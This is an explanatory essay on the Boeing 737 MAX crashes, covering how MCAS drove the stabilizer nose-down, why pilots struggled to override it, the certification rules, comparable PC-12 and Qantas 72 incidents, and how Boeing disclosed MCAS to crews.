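# The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the pilots' power to override MCAS

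## How the 737 MAX is trimmed and what MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the successor to the 737 Next Generation (NG). Two of them crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, shortly after leaving Jakarta, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. On both flights, a sensor beside the nose gave a false reading, and a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) reacted by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The pilots were free to stop this by using either of two switches between their seats to cut power to the motor that MCAS was driving. Another Lion Air crew had used those switches the night before the first crash, on the same aircraft with the same fault, and had landed safely.

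### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

A 737 pilot controls pitch, which is how far the nose points up or down, with two kinds of surface on the tail. The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the back of the aircraft, and the elevators are hinged panels along its rear edge. The elevators follow the control column. When the pilot pulls, they tilt up, the airflow presses the tail down and the nose rises. Elevators are better for brief corrections than lasting ones, because the pilot has to keep pulling or pushing for as long as the correction is needed.

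The stabilizer makes the lasting corrections. Trimming the aircraft means moving the stabilizer until the nose stays where the pilot wants it with no hand on the column. The whole surface pivots through about 17 degrees, and a scale in the cockpit shows its position in one-degree units. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by the Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash (KNKT), gives zero as the full nose-down position and about four units as the point where the stabilizer is parallel to the aircraft's centerline. Lower numbers therefore mean more nose-down. The crew choose a setting before takeoff to suit the center of gravity, and the setting has to change in flight as speed, flaps and fuel load change.

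Any remaining error is called mistrim, and the pilot feels it as force on the column. If the stabilizer moves two degrees nose-down while the pilot wants to fly level, the pilot must hold the elevators up against it while the column constantly pulls back toward its resting position. Hydraulic actuators move the elevators, so this resistance is artificial, and a feel computer sets it from the airspeed and the stabilizer's position. The force grows with speed and with the size of the error. Because the stabilizer is larger than the elevators, a big enough mistrim overpowers them, and pulling on the column no longer helps.

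One electric motor drives the stabilizer. The pilots run it with thumb switches on their control wheels, called the electric trim switches. The autopilot and other automatic functions run it through a separate circuit. A trim wheel beside each pilot's knee is connected to the tail by cables and spins whenever the stabilizer moves. With the motor off, a pilot can fold out a handle on the wheel and crank it to move the stabilizer.

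### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX differs from the NG chiefly in its engines, which have a larger fan and a redesigned housing, or nacelle. Boeing's early tests and analysis showed that these changes pushed the nose up at mid-range Mach numbers (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) and a high angle of attack (AOA), according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). AOA is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from the wing and much of the lift is lost.

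US airworthiness rules require the pilot to pull harder on the column as the load factor, the number of g the aircraft experiences in a maneuver, increases. At high angles of attack, the nose-up push from the new nacelles risked reducing the pull needed when it should have increased. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which moved the stabilizer slightly nose-down during the maneuver so that the pilot had to pull harder to reach the same load factor.

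Trim normally reduces the force a pilot has to hold on the controls, but MCAS used the trim motor to increase it. Boeing built MCAS as an extension of the existing Speed Trim System, an automatic function that moves the stabilizer to help the aircraft hold its speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2020) therefore classes MCAS as an aid to handling qualities. Besides the regulatory reason for MCAS, KNKT gives a commercial one, which was that the MAX would handle so much like the NG that NG pilots would need no simulator training to fly it.

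When Boeing assessed the hazards of MCAS in late 2012, the system could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. One of the test scenarios was a wind-up turn, a steadily tightening turn that airline pilots have little reason to fly. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help near the stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low Mach numbers with the wings level. The force of air on a surface is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, so the stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low Mach, shrinking to 0.65 degrees at high Mach. Boeing left the hazard grade for MCAS at "major", the second of four levels of severity.

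The revision made an unwanted command longer and more likely to matter. KNKT puts the stabilizer's movement at 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate, the original 0.6 degrees takes a little over two seconds and the revised 2.5 degrees takes about nine, which is close to the length of the first command on each accident flight. The stabilizer can travel only 4.2 degrees nose-down from level, so the investigators reckoned that two uncorrected commands were enough to reach that limit. Every flight also spends its first minutes at low Mach numbers, close to the ground.

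### The logic of a command

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked as follows.

1. The aircraft is in the air, the autopilot is off and the flaps are fully up.
2. The AOA reading rises above a threshold that varies with Mach number.
3. The flight control computer drives the stabilizer nose-down, by an amount it calculates from the AOA and the Mach number, for up to about nine seconds.
4. If the AOA falls below a second threshold, the computer returns the stabilizer to where it started.
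5. If a pilot presses an electric trim switch, the command stops and the stabilizer follows the pilot's switch.
6. Five seconds after the pilot lets go, MCAS is ready again. If the reading is still high, it issues a new command, again of up to 2.5 degrees.

The reading in step 2 came from a single sensor. The aircraft has two flight control computers and two AOA vanes, one on each side of the nose, but only one computer runs MCAS on a given flight, and it uses the vane on its own side. The left computer runs MCAS on the first flight after the aircraft powers up, and the two then alternate from flight to flight. Flight 610 was the first of the day, so MCAS used the left vane, which read about 21 degrees too high, and not the right vane, which was working.

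Step 4 explains why the fault did not correct itself. When the angle of attack really is high, the command lowers the nose, the angle and its reading fall, and the stabilizer moves back. A false reading stays high whatever the aircraft does, even with the nose pointing at the ground, so each time a pilot trims, step 6 leads back to step 3.

The designers had assumed that a pilot who trimmed against MCAS would keep pressing the switch until the aircraft was back in balance. Each new command would then start from balanced trim, and MCAS could move the stabilizer no more than 2.5 degrees away from it. If the pilot pressed only briefly, the next command started with the aircraft still out of balance, and the movements could add up to more than 2.5 degrees. Late in flight 610, one command moved the stabilizer from 5.4 units to 3.4 in eight seconds. The first officer's answering press brought it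 back only to 3.6, and the commands that followed started from about there. A pilot who never touched the trim switches would have faced only one command, because nothing would have reset MCAS.

Because of the flap condition in step 1, extending the flaps would also have stopped MCAS, but a crew would have had to know about MCAS to realize this, and the flight manuals did not mention the system. The NTSB notes that the crew of flight 610 had the flaps out for almost two minutes after the first two MCAS commands. After they retracted the flaps, more than twenty further commands followed in six minutes. The FAA (2022) later listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of the stabilizer movement as separate safety issues, and Boeing's redesign addressed all three.

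### Why pulling the column did not stop it

Every 737 has a safeguard that should have stopped this. Each control column operates a set of column cutout switches, which interrupt any electrical command that moves the stabilizer against the pilot's own input. If the stabilizer is moving nose-down and the pilot pulls back, the motor stops. The pilot doesn't need to know what has gone wrong, because pulling back is the natural reaction to the nose dropping.

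MCAS was designed to act when a pilot is pulling hard and the angle of attack is rising. The column is already back at that point, so the ordinary switch would have blocked every MCAS command. Boeing therefore modified the switching module on the first officer's side to disable the aft cutout while MCAS was active. The cutout worked again as soon as the command ended. KNKT found that the captain of flight 610 began to pull less than two seconds into the first command, but that the stabilizer kept moving nose-down for ten seconds. His pull would have stopped the motor if any other automatic function had been driving it.

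The modification was hard to avoid given the purpose of MCAS, because the position of the column does not show whether a pilot is pulling toward a stall or resisting a false command. MCAS needed another signal to tell the two apart, and the only one on the MAX as delivered was the AOA reading, which had failed.

### What the pilots could do

That left four controls, and each did part of the job.

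| Control | What it does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Raises the nose at once, through the elevators | MCAS keeps running and the mistrim remains, so the pilot must go on pulling |
| Electric trim switches | Stop the command and move the stabilizer back for as long as the pilot presses | A new command follows after five seconds if the reading is still high |
| Cutout switches | Disconnect the motor from MCAS, the autopilot and the electric trim switches | The stabilizer stays where it was, mistrim included |
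| Trim wheel | Moves the stabilizer by hand | MCAS can still drive the motor unless the pilot has cut it out |

A pilot can also stop the stabilizer by grabbing the spinning trim wheel, as the former Boeing engineer Peter Lemme pointed out in *stabilizer trim* (2018) on his blog, Satcom Guru. This holds the stabilizer in place but does not correct its position.

No single control in the table both stops MCAS's commands and restores the balance, so a lasting recovery takes two, and their order matters. A pilot who trims electrically until the column is light and then moves the cutout switches has a balanced aircraft and no MCAS. Moving the switches first also stops MCAS, but it leaves the aircraft out of trim, and only the hand wheel can correct that. The crew of Lion Air flight 043, which survived, trimmed against MCAS repeatedly before the captain cut out the motor. When he set the switches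 back to normal, the trouble returned almost immediately, so he cut the motor out again and flew on to Jakarta with manual trim.

Boeing's written answer to unwanted stabilizer movement was the runaway stabilizer procedure, which 737 pilots learn by heart. In the NTSB's summary it has four steps:

1. Hold the control column firmly.
2. Disengage the autopilot and the autothrottle, if they are engaged.
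3. Set the cutout switches to CUTOUT.
4. Trim the aircraft manually.

The NG version of the checklist, as quoted by pilots in the online forum discussion *B737 RUNAWAY STABILIZER NNC* (2019), also tells the crew to leave the autopilot off and, after using the cutout switches, to grasp and hold the trim wheel. The four steps do not include trimming electrically before the cutout. The Seattle Times article *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (Baker and Gates, 2019) reports that this appears at the bottom of the checklist, as something pilots can do first to relieve the forces. A crew that went quickly from the second step to the third could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still lock in the mistrim.

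### The cutout switches

The NG had a possible remedy for that risk, which the MAX removed. Both models have two cutout switches side by side. Baker and Gates established from flight manuals that on the NG, the left switch could disable the pilots' electric trim, while the right one, labelled "AUTO PILOT", could disable automatic trim alone. A pilot could therefore turn off automatic trim and still move the stabilizer with the thumb switch. On the MAX, the switches are labelled "PRI" and "B/U", for primary and backup, and either one cuts all power to the motor, so pilots could no longer disconnect MCAS without also losing their own electric trim.

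The crew of flight 302 cut out the trim motor while the aircraft was still mistrimmed nose-down, and afterwards they were apparently unable to turn the trim wheel. To get electric trim back, they had to restore power to the motor, which also allowed MCAS to use it. Flight data from the last half-minute fit this account, showing two brief presses of the electric trim switches and, five seconds later, another automatic nose-down command.

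Lemme told Baker and Gates that the old wiring would have saved the flight, because after the Lion Air crash Boeing could have told pilots to move only the "AUTO PILOT" switch and keep trimming normally. Boeing replied that its procedure had always called for both switches and that the new wiring merely matched it. A veteran 737 test pilot and Dennis Tajer, a 737 captain and pilots' union spokesman, could think of no procedure that used only one. This weakens Lemme's case but doesn't refute it. Under the existing checklist, the crew would have moved both switches, so the old wiring alone would have made no difference. Lemme's remedy also required a new instruction, which would not have worked with the MAX's wiring.

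Douglas Moss, an aviation consultant and airline pilot, defended the simpler arrangement, arguing that people pulling on a control column with 80 to 100 pounds of force are poor at troubleshooting. Moving one switch is no harder than moving two, but as the aircraft pitched down, the crew would first have had to distinguish a false MCAS command from a motor that had jammed and was running on its own, which requires cutting all power. The FAA's list of differences between the NG and the MAX described the change to the switches only as one of "nomenclature".

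## What turns a right to override into real authority

On both accident flights, the pilots had permission to stop MCAS and switches that would stop it. Having both permission and a control is formal authority. A pilot with formal authority can still have little effective authority, which is the ability to use the control correctly and in time, in the conditions where the pilot needs it.

### Where the pilots' formal authority came from

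The right to override comes from the captain's legal position. Under the US regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, published in the eCFR, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. The Lion Air and Ethiopian captains flew under their own countries' laws, but the international rules of the air contain the same principle. Neither captain needed permission from Boeing, the airline or an air traffic controller to switch off an automatic system.

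A captain's legal authority is mostly over people. A rule for US airlines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the captain full authority, "without limitation", over the other crew members and their duties. A first officer must therefore let go of the controls when the captain says so. The captain can't give a flight control computer the same order, because it does whatever its designers built it to do. A captain's command over automation depends on separate rules that bind the manufacturer.

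The main rule for a system like MCAS is section 25.672 of the US airworthiness standards. The FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022) gives the text, which took effect in May 1970. The rule applies when an aircraft needs an automatic system to meet the flight characteristics requirements, as the MAX needed MCAS. Paragraph (a) requires a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if the pilot did not know of it. Paragraph (c) requires that after any single failure, at any approved speed or altitude, the aircraft remain safely controllable and able to continue flying and land.

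Paragraph (b) establishes the right to override by requiring that the design permit "initial counteraction" of a failure "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". The pilot may do this by deactivating the system or its failed part, or by moving the flight controls "in the normal sense", which means pulling back if the nose is dropping. On the MAX, pilots could use the cutout switches for the first method and, within limits, the control column for the second. A companion rule, 25.671(c), lists the failures covered, including any single failure other than a jam. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised that rule, but Boeing had certified the MAX under the older text.

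Paragraph (b) requires less than it may appear to, because a pilot who can hold the nose up for the first few seconds has achieved initial counteraction, even with the stabilizer still out of place. Only paragraph (c) deals with the rest of the flight. The rule also doesn't define exceptional skill or strength numerically, so anyone who applies it has to assume what an ordinary pilot would do.

Boeing supplied one. Its safety analysis of the MAX trim system, which the FAA (2022) released, concluded that a crew could fly on and land after any single failure of that system without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment of MCAS hazards used four assumptions, based on FAA guidance:

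- Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded input and can counteract it by normal control movements, without a specific procedure.
- Countering the failure does not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce any increased control force, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews follow their memorised procedures to deal with the failure.

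The first two assumptions nearly repeat paragraph (b), so the analysis partly assumed what the rule requires a manufacturer to show about a design. Boeing did also put pilots in an engineering simulator and move the stabilizer at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command, but without the other alerts that a faulty AOA sensor would set off. So the assumptions had some evidence behind them, but it came from an easier problem than the one the crews later faced.

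Later reviews of the certification differed on where the fault lay. A document published by the Senate Commerce Committee argues that MCAS failed paragraph (c), because a single failure led to unsafe flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, is more cautious. The panel found that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as one complete function, which made it difficult to judge whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance. The answer depends largely on how quickly pilots respond. After one AOA vane fails, the aircraft is safely controllable if an ordinary crew trims away the force and cuts out the motor within seconds, but it may not be if they take minutes.

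The last source of formal authority was the runaway stabilizer procedure, which turned the crews' right to use the cutout switches into an instruction to use them. On paper, crews had all the authority they needed to override MCAS.

### The conditions for effective authority

For a pilot to stop an automatic action in practice, six things have to be true.

1. Knowledge: the pilot knows that the automation can act in this way.
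2. Notice: the pilot realizes that it is doing so now.
3. Choice: the pilot picks the right response and the right control.
4. Time: the pilot can finish the response before the aircraft is beyond recovery.
5. Strength: the pilot can physically move the controls and hold them.
6. Response: the aircraft reacts, and the reaction restores control.

The pilot needs all six of these conditions. A crew that diagnoses the problem perfectly still fails if it can't move the trim wheel, and a bigger switch doesn't help if the crew doesn't know to use it. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances of meeting each condition, given that the earlier ones have been met. If, for illustration, a crew had a 95 percent chance of meeting each condition, its chance of meeting all six would be 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74 percent. If five conditions were certain and the sixth had a 10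 percent chance, the overall chance would be 10 percent.

The links depend on each other more than the arithmetic implies. A pilot who is slow to notice a failure has less time to respond. In a trim failure, the delay also lets the mistrim grow, so correcting it takes more strength. An error early in the chain can therefore make a later link fail, even if that link was sound when the emergency began.

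Knowledge is the condition most open to dispute. The crew of flight 043 survived without ever having heard of MCAS. They knew that a stabilizer can run away and that the cutout switches stop the motor, and that was eventually enough. Boeing's assumptions imply that it should always be enough, since the procedure is the same whatever is driving the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took the opposing view, that pilots who have not read about a system may fail to recognize its malfunction or may not know how to respond. Both views can be right about different crews. Pilots need at least to know the effect of the failure, but it is easier to notice the failure and choose the response if they also know the cause.

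The term "effective authority" also becomes circular and explains nothing if every crash counts as proof that the pilots lacked it. To avoid this, one has to ask, without using the outcome as evidence, what a normally trained crew could have done in the same cockpit with the same indications and forces. A crew that had the knowledge, cues, time and strength to act but did nothing had effective authority and failed to use it. The word "exceptional" in paragraph (b) sets a similar standard.

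### Responsibility and skill

Responsibility concerns who must answer for the outcome. The US regulation puts it in the same sentence as final authority, and the two go together for most of a captain's decisions. The captain chooses whether to take off, divert or turn back, so it is fair that the captain answers for the choice. But a designer who adds automation can reduce what a pilot is able to control without changing what the pilot is responsible for. The US airline rules hold the captain responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and airplane, and they make no exception for when a computer is moving the tail.

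Human-factors researchers had described this split long before the MAX. *Behind Human Error* (1994), by David Woods and colleagues, treats it as a double bind in which people are held responsible for results they lack the authority to bring about. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), the NASA researcher Charles Billings reasoned that because pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight, they must be in command. He argued that to command they must be involved, and to be involved they must be informed. On this view, the designer must give the pilot information as well as a switch.

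A captain who loses control is still responsible in some sense. Someone on board has to keep making decisions, and the captain still has a duty to do whatever is possible. But it is hard to blame a person for failing to do what no ordinary pilot could have done. How far that excuses the MAX crews is a separate question that depends on what they did.

Effective authority depends on the aircraft and the situation as well as the pilot. A skilled pilot can make up for some weaknesses, for instance by recognizing a fault sooner, which gains time. But if a design works only for the best pilots, only those pilots have authority, and paragraph (b) rules that out for transport aircraft. Two incidents on other aircraft show the difference between skill and authority. In one, a remedy existed but the pilot missed it. In the other, an experienced captain did the right thing at once, but the aircraft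 did not respond for two seconds.

### The Pilatus PC-12: the wrong switch

Five weeks after flight 302 crashed, a single-engine Pilatus PC-12 of Australia's Royal Flying Doctor Service took off from Merredin, Western Australia, just after midnight with a pilot, a nurse, a doctor and a patient on board. About 90 seconds later, at 1,400 feet above the ground, a relay stuck closed and the trim motor began to drive the stabilizer nose-down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed what followed in *Pitch trim runaway (uninterrupted) and partial loss of control* (2020).

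The pilot knew that this could happen and had trained for it. A spoken warning and a red message both identified the fault as a trim runaway. The pilot immediately began the emergency procedure from memory. The first item was to move the Trim Interrupt switch, which would stop all trim movement, but about six seconds after the warning, the pilot moved the Flap Interrupt switch instead.

The two switches looked the same and sat close together on the center console. The power lever, pushed forward for the climb, hid the correct switch but not the other one. The pilot had also dimmed the cockpit lights for the night, and was pulling on the column with both hands and could take one off only briefly. Sixteen seconds after the warning, the trim reached its full nose-down limit. The nose had dropped from 9.5 degrees above the horizon to 7.5 degrees below it, and the speed kept rising to 210 knots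 before the pilot reduced power. Pulling as hard as possible with both hands could not fully counteract the force.

About 34 seconds after the warning, the pilot correctly carried out the next item, pulling the circuit breaker for the main trim system, which cut off the failed relay. The pilot could then have rebalanced the aircraft with a single switch, using a separate backup trim motor. But pulling the breaker could only stop the main motor, which had already reached its limit, so the pilot felt no change in the controls. The only sign that it had worked was that the warning message went out.

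The checklist made matters worse. Its next items applied only "if trim runaway continues", and it had no instruction for the much more likely case that the runaway had stopped. Item 5 was to pull the breaker that powered the backup trim, which the list didn't mention until item 8. The pilot worked down the list, disabled the backup, briefly restored power to the faulty relay, and then pressed the backup switch with no result. The doctor, in the seat behind, reached forward and pulled on the other control column. The aircraft twice sank to 400 feet or less above the ground before they got it back to the runway, with nobody hurt.

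The pilot had the necessary knowledge and noticed the problem but confused the switches, and that mistake used up the pilot's strength. There is a real case for attributing the error to the individual. Pilatus had records of 57 trim runaways and no report of another pilot confusing the switches, and it held that pilots must understand the purpose of the procedure and ingrain it through training. The ATSB accepted that the risk was generally not high but noted that it might depend on the phase of flight and the conditions. It also did not consider the pilot's relative inexperience important. A more experienced colleague, who had been through three earlier runaways and knew the checklist, had also misread the indications.

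Training contributed to the problem. The Flying Doctor Service misunderstood which circuit breaker powered the autopilot's trim, so its pilots commonly practised continuing to the later checklist items. In these drills, they also usually touched the switches without moving them. Pilatus had warned in a 2017 letter about pilots operating the flap switch by mistake, but this pilot did not know of the letter. Pilatus recirculated it after the incident. The ATSB would have preferred a physical change that removed the hazard, and noted that the switches remained identical and side by side.

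### Qantas flight 72: two seconds without control

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers and 12 crew. On an A330 the pilot's sidestick sends signals to flight control computers, which move the elevators. The sidestick has no mechanical link to the elevators. One of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, including some for the angle of attack.

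The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the computers' protection against this. The computers compared the AOA values from all three units, and if one of the two main values departed sharply from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. The method worked except when several spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. That happened two minutes after the false data began, and the computers pitched the nose down. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

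The captain, Kevin Sullivan, was a former US Navy fighter pilot with more than 17,000 flying hours. The ATSB found from the flight recorder that he pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but the flight control system did not respond for about two seconds. The aircraft lost about 150 feet in that time and 690 feet before it began to climb back to its assigned height. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again. Sullivan pulled back, and the system again did not respond for at least two seconds.

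"I was basically a passenger at that point," Sullivan told the aviation news outlet AIN (2017). He said he then let go of the stick. The recorder data suggest that control returned because the false command had ended. The missing condition was the aircraft's response to the pilot. The investigators judged the crew's actions timely and appropriate, and more skill would probably not have helped. Before the first pitch-down, none of the cautions on the display had pointed to a flight control problem, and no crew could have diagnosed the fault and disconnected the right unit within two seconds.

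Sullivan's legal authority and his responsibility for everyone on board did not change during those two seconds. After the second pitch-down, the crew could not rule out a third. Messages kept scrolling across the display, but none gave the crew a useful action to take, and the airline's maintenance staff, reached by satellite phone, could not recommend one at first either. The crew used the authority they still had to fly by hand and land at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport. According to AIN, Sullivan suffered from post-traumatic stress disorder and the memory of the injured passengers, and he gave up flying in 2015.

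The aircraft was high enough to survive those two seconds. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the design flaw could have produced a worse outcome, so it graded the flaw's effect as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". The flaw had caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours, which was rare enough to meet the certification requirements for a hazardous effect. So regulators can accept pilots briefly losing control to a computer, if this almost never happens and the aircraft survives it. Airbus still gave crews a procedure for the fault and then redesigned how the computers handled AOA data.

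Boeing's assessment of MCAS depended much more on the crew. The NTSB found that the "major" rating for an unwanted MCAS command assumed the pilots would respond in time. That rating determined the safety requirements the system had to meet. The pilots' ability to override MCAS in practice was therefore part of the aircraft's protection against a false angle-of-attack reading, but the analysis had largely assumed that ability.

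## What pilots were told about MCAS

Boeing had not told the crews of Lion Air flights 043 and 610 that MCAS existed when they took off in October 2018. The crew of flight 302 had more information in March 2019, because Boeing and the FAA had sent out warnings by then, but their plane still crashed. A pilot can know three things about a function like MCAS: that it exists, how its failure looks from the cockpit, and what to do when it fails. The captain of flight 043 knew only the third, from the general procedure for a runaway stabilizer, and had to work out in the air that it applied.

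### Why Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals

A pilot qualified on the 737 NG needed only a course on the differences between the two aircraft before flying the MAX. In the United States, the FAA's Flight Standardization Board sets the minimum level of training for such courses, on a scale from A to E. Boeing wanted Level B, which a pilot can complete on a computer. Simulator training would have cost the airlines money and taken pilots off the schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training.

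*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes Level B training as a design objective and links it to Boeing's handling of MCAS. In June 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to the Speed Trim System, which the 737 NG already had.

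In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA's training board to agree to leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training course. He said that it worked far outside normal flying and that pilots would not notice it. This fairly described the original design, but Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds that same month.

As the NTSB has pointed out, Boeing told the FAA in July 2016 that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, but it told the engineers who were judging whether the aircraft was airworthy. The training board, in another part of the agency, still believed that MCAS was confined to high-speed maneuvers. In November 2016 Forkner saw MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct the board. Two months later he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the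 draft list of differences, and the board's final report, in July 2017, set Level B training without mentioning the system.

Airlines based their manuals and courses on that report and on Boeing's own documents, so pilots around the world had the same gap in their training. The Ethiopian investigators, in a passage quoted by AirInsight, described an "error of omission" in Boeing's failure to disclose MCAS to operators early on. Lion Air considered simulator training for its MAX pilots in 2017, but Boeing staff talked the airline out of it. Simulator training would have helped with MCAS only if the syllabus had included a false MCAS command, but a board that knew what the revised MCAS could do would have had a reason to ask for one.

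### Whether a failure looked like a runaway stabilizer

Boeing defended the omission by arguing that pilots did not need to know about MCAS, because a false command would look like a runaway stabilizer and crews had already memorized how to respond to one. In November 2018, Boeing vice president Mike Sinnett told American Airlines' pilots that the company tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information.

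The principle behind this is sound. An airliner has thousands of parts that can fail, and no pilot can learn the logic of each one. The NTSB argued in its comments on the Ethiopian report, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, that procedures should let crews respond to the effects they can see without first understanding the system behind them, because time is short in an emergency. Flight 043 is good evidence for Boeing on this point.

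However, the principle depends on the failure looking like the one in the checklist. The runaway stabilizer checklist was for continuous uncommanded movement, but MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts and paused whenever the pilot trimmed. A pilot who has just trimmed and felt the aircraft respond can easily take the pause to mean that the problem has gone away. A turning trim wheel was not in itself a sign of trouble either, because the Speed Trim System also moves the wheel during ordinary flights.

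After landing, the crew of flight 043 reported that the Speed Trim System had been "running to the wrong direction", according to KNKT. They had seen the stabilizer move when it should not and, as one would expect of pilots who did not know about MCAS, mistakenly attributed the movement to the closest system they knew about. They had stopped the movement without the right explanation, which supports Boeing's position, but the wrong explanation affected what they could pass on.

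In the maintenance log, the captain of flight 043 recorded disagreements in the speed and altitude readings and a warning light for the control-feel system. The entry did not mention that the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall, had run continuously, or that the crew had used the runaway stabilizer procedure. KNKT found that this omission made it harder for the engineers in Jakarta and the next morning's crew to respond properly. The crew of flight 610 did not know what Boeing knew about MCAS, or that the cutout switches had worked for the previous crew.

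Boeing's reason is therefore sound for how pilots should respond to the problem, but not for how they would recognize it. The name "MCAS" would have been of little use to a pilot, but a few sentences on how the system behaved, including the flap condition, would have helped much more. KNKT similarly listed the lack of guidance on MCAS among the factors that contributed to the first crash.

### The bulletin and the directive

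On 6 November 2018, eight days after flight 610 crashed, Boeing sent airlines a two-page bulletin for their flight crew operations manuals. Its stated purpose, in the copy for the Brazilian airline Gol (Boeing, *Uncommanded Nose Down Stabilizer Trim Due to Erroneous Angle of Attack*, 2018), was to emphasize the procedures in the runaway stabilizer checklist. Boeing likewise told The Air Current that the bulletin directed operators to existing procedures.

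The next day the FAA (2018) issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order. The agency warned of an excessive nose-down attitude, a large loss of altitude and possible impact with the ground. Operators had three days to add the instructions to their flight manuals. In the version later printed in the Federal Register, the FAA (2018) said it had issued the order because Boeing's analysis showed that one false high AOA reading could lead to repeated nose-down commands.

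The two documents explained that a bad AOA reading could make the trim system move the stabilizer nose-down for up to ten seconds at a time. Boeing's bulletin added that the movement could start again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switches. *After first 737 Max crash, why did Boeing's pilot warning fail* (Levin, 2020) notes that pilots also got a list of nine possible symptoms. These included a stick shaker on one side only, growing nose-down force on the column, an autopilot that would not engage, and the "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which did not work on most of the fleet. If the stabilizer moved by itself together with any of these, the crew were to carry out the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the stabilizer trim cutout switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. A closing note said that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the column forces before moving the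 cutout switches.

Neither document named MCAS or explained its purpose. The Ethiopian investigators also faulted the directive for leaving out the flap condition, a serious gap for any crew deciding whether to retract the flaps after a stick shaker at takeoff. John Cox, a former airline pilot and safety consultant, told Levin that the bulletin listed the failures that could occur together but did not warn how chaotic they could be. The note about electric trim came last, so it was easy to miss.

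Boeing named MCAS a few days later, on 10 November, in a message to all MAX operators. The message said that MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. By then the news media were also reporting on it. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) lists the absence of MCAS procedures from the manuals and training as a contributing factor in the second crash. The NTSB called the finding about documentation misleading, because Boeing had given the information to every MAX operator four months before. The EAIB is right about the manuals and the course as Boeing first supplied them. The NTSB is right that an Ethiopian Airlines manager could have known the main facts by mid-November. But the message went to airlines, and the page Boeing supplied for the pilot's handbook included neither the name MCAS nor the flap condition.

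### Ethiopian Airlines and its questions

Ethiopian Airlines put the directive into its manuals, and within two days of Boeing's bulletin a senior pilot had emailed the airline's crews to repeat the warning, according to records that Bloomberg reviewed.

It is less certain how well the crews absorbed the bulletin. Bernd Kai von Hoesslin, a Canadian who flew for the airline until 2019, told Bloomberg that he often quizzed his copilots about it and that most could not answer detailed questions. The airline called him a disgruntled former employee and disputed his account. He is one witness with a grievance, but two agencies without one made a similar criticism. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that the NTSB and the French investigation bureau, the BEA, both suggested that the airline had not made sure its pilots were trained in the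 measures Boeing recommended. An email shows only that the airline sent the information. Pilots usually need simulator practice to be able to use it when the stick shaker is going.

Ethiopian Airlines' chief pilot was not satisfied with the bulletin, and on 1 December 2018 he emailed Boeing a set of detailed questions. The second asked what crews should deal with first if an MCAS fault set off several emergencies at once. *Email From Boeing to Ethiopian Airlines sheds light on a tragic crash*, the Oman Observer's reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Boeing's chief pilot, Jim Webb, proposed declining to answer the first two questions and referring the airline to existing guidance. Most of his colleagues agreed. Simon Lie, a Boeing investigator working on the Lion Air crash, wrote that he thought Boeing could answer the second question without breaking the rules of the investigation,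 but said he would defer to the others.

Webb replied on 3 December that "the first two questions directly relate to the accident scenario" and that he could not address them. He added that the airline was welcome to ask more about the bulletin and the system. Boeing justified this by citing Annex 13, the international agreement on accident investigations, which limits what a company assisting an inquiry may disclose. AVweb's *Damning New Evidence In Boeing's 737 MAX Response* reports that a former chair of the NTSB rejected this justification, saying the rule should not stop companies from disclosing critical safety data. Lie's email shows that a specialist inside Boeing also had doubts at the time. The Oman Observer article says Boeing was meanwhile briefing US airlines on MCAS in some detail.

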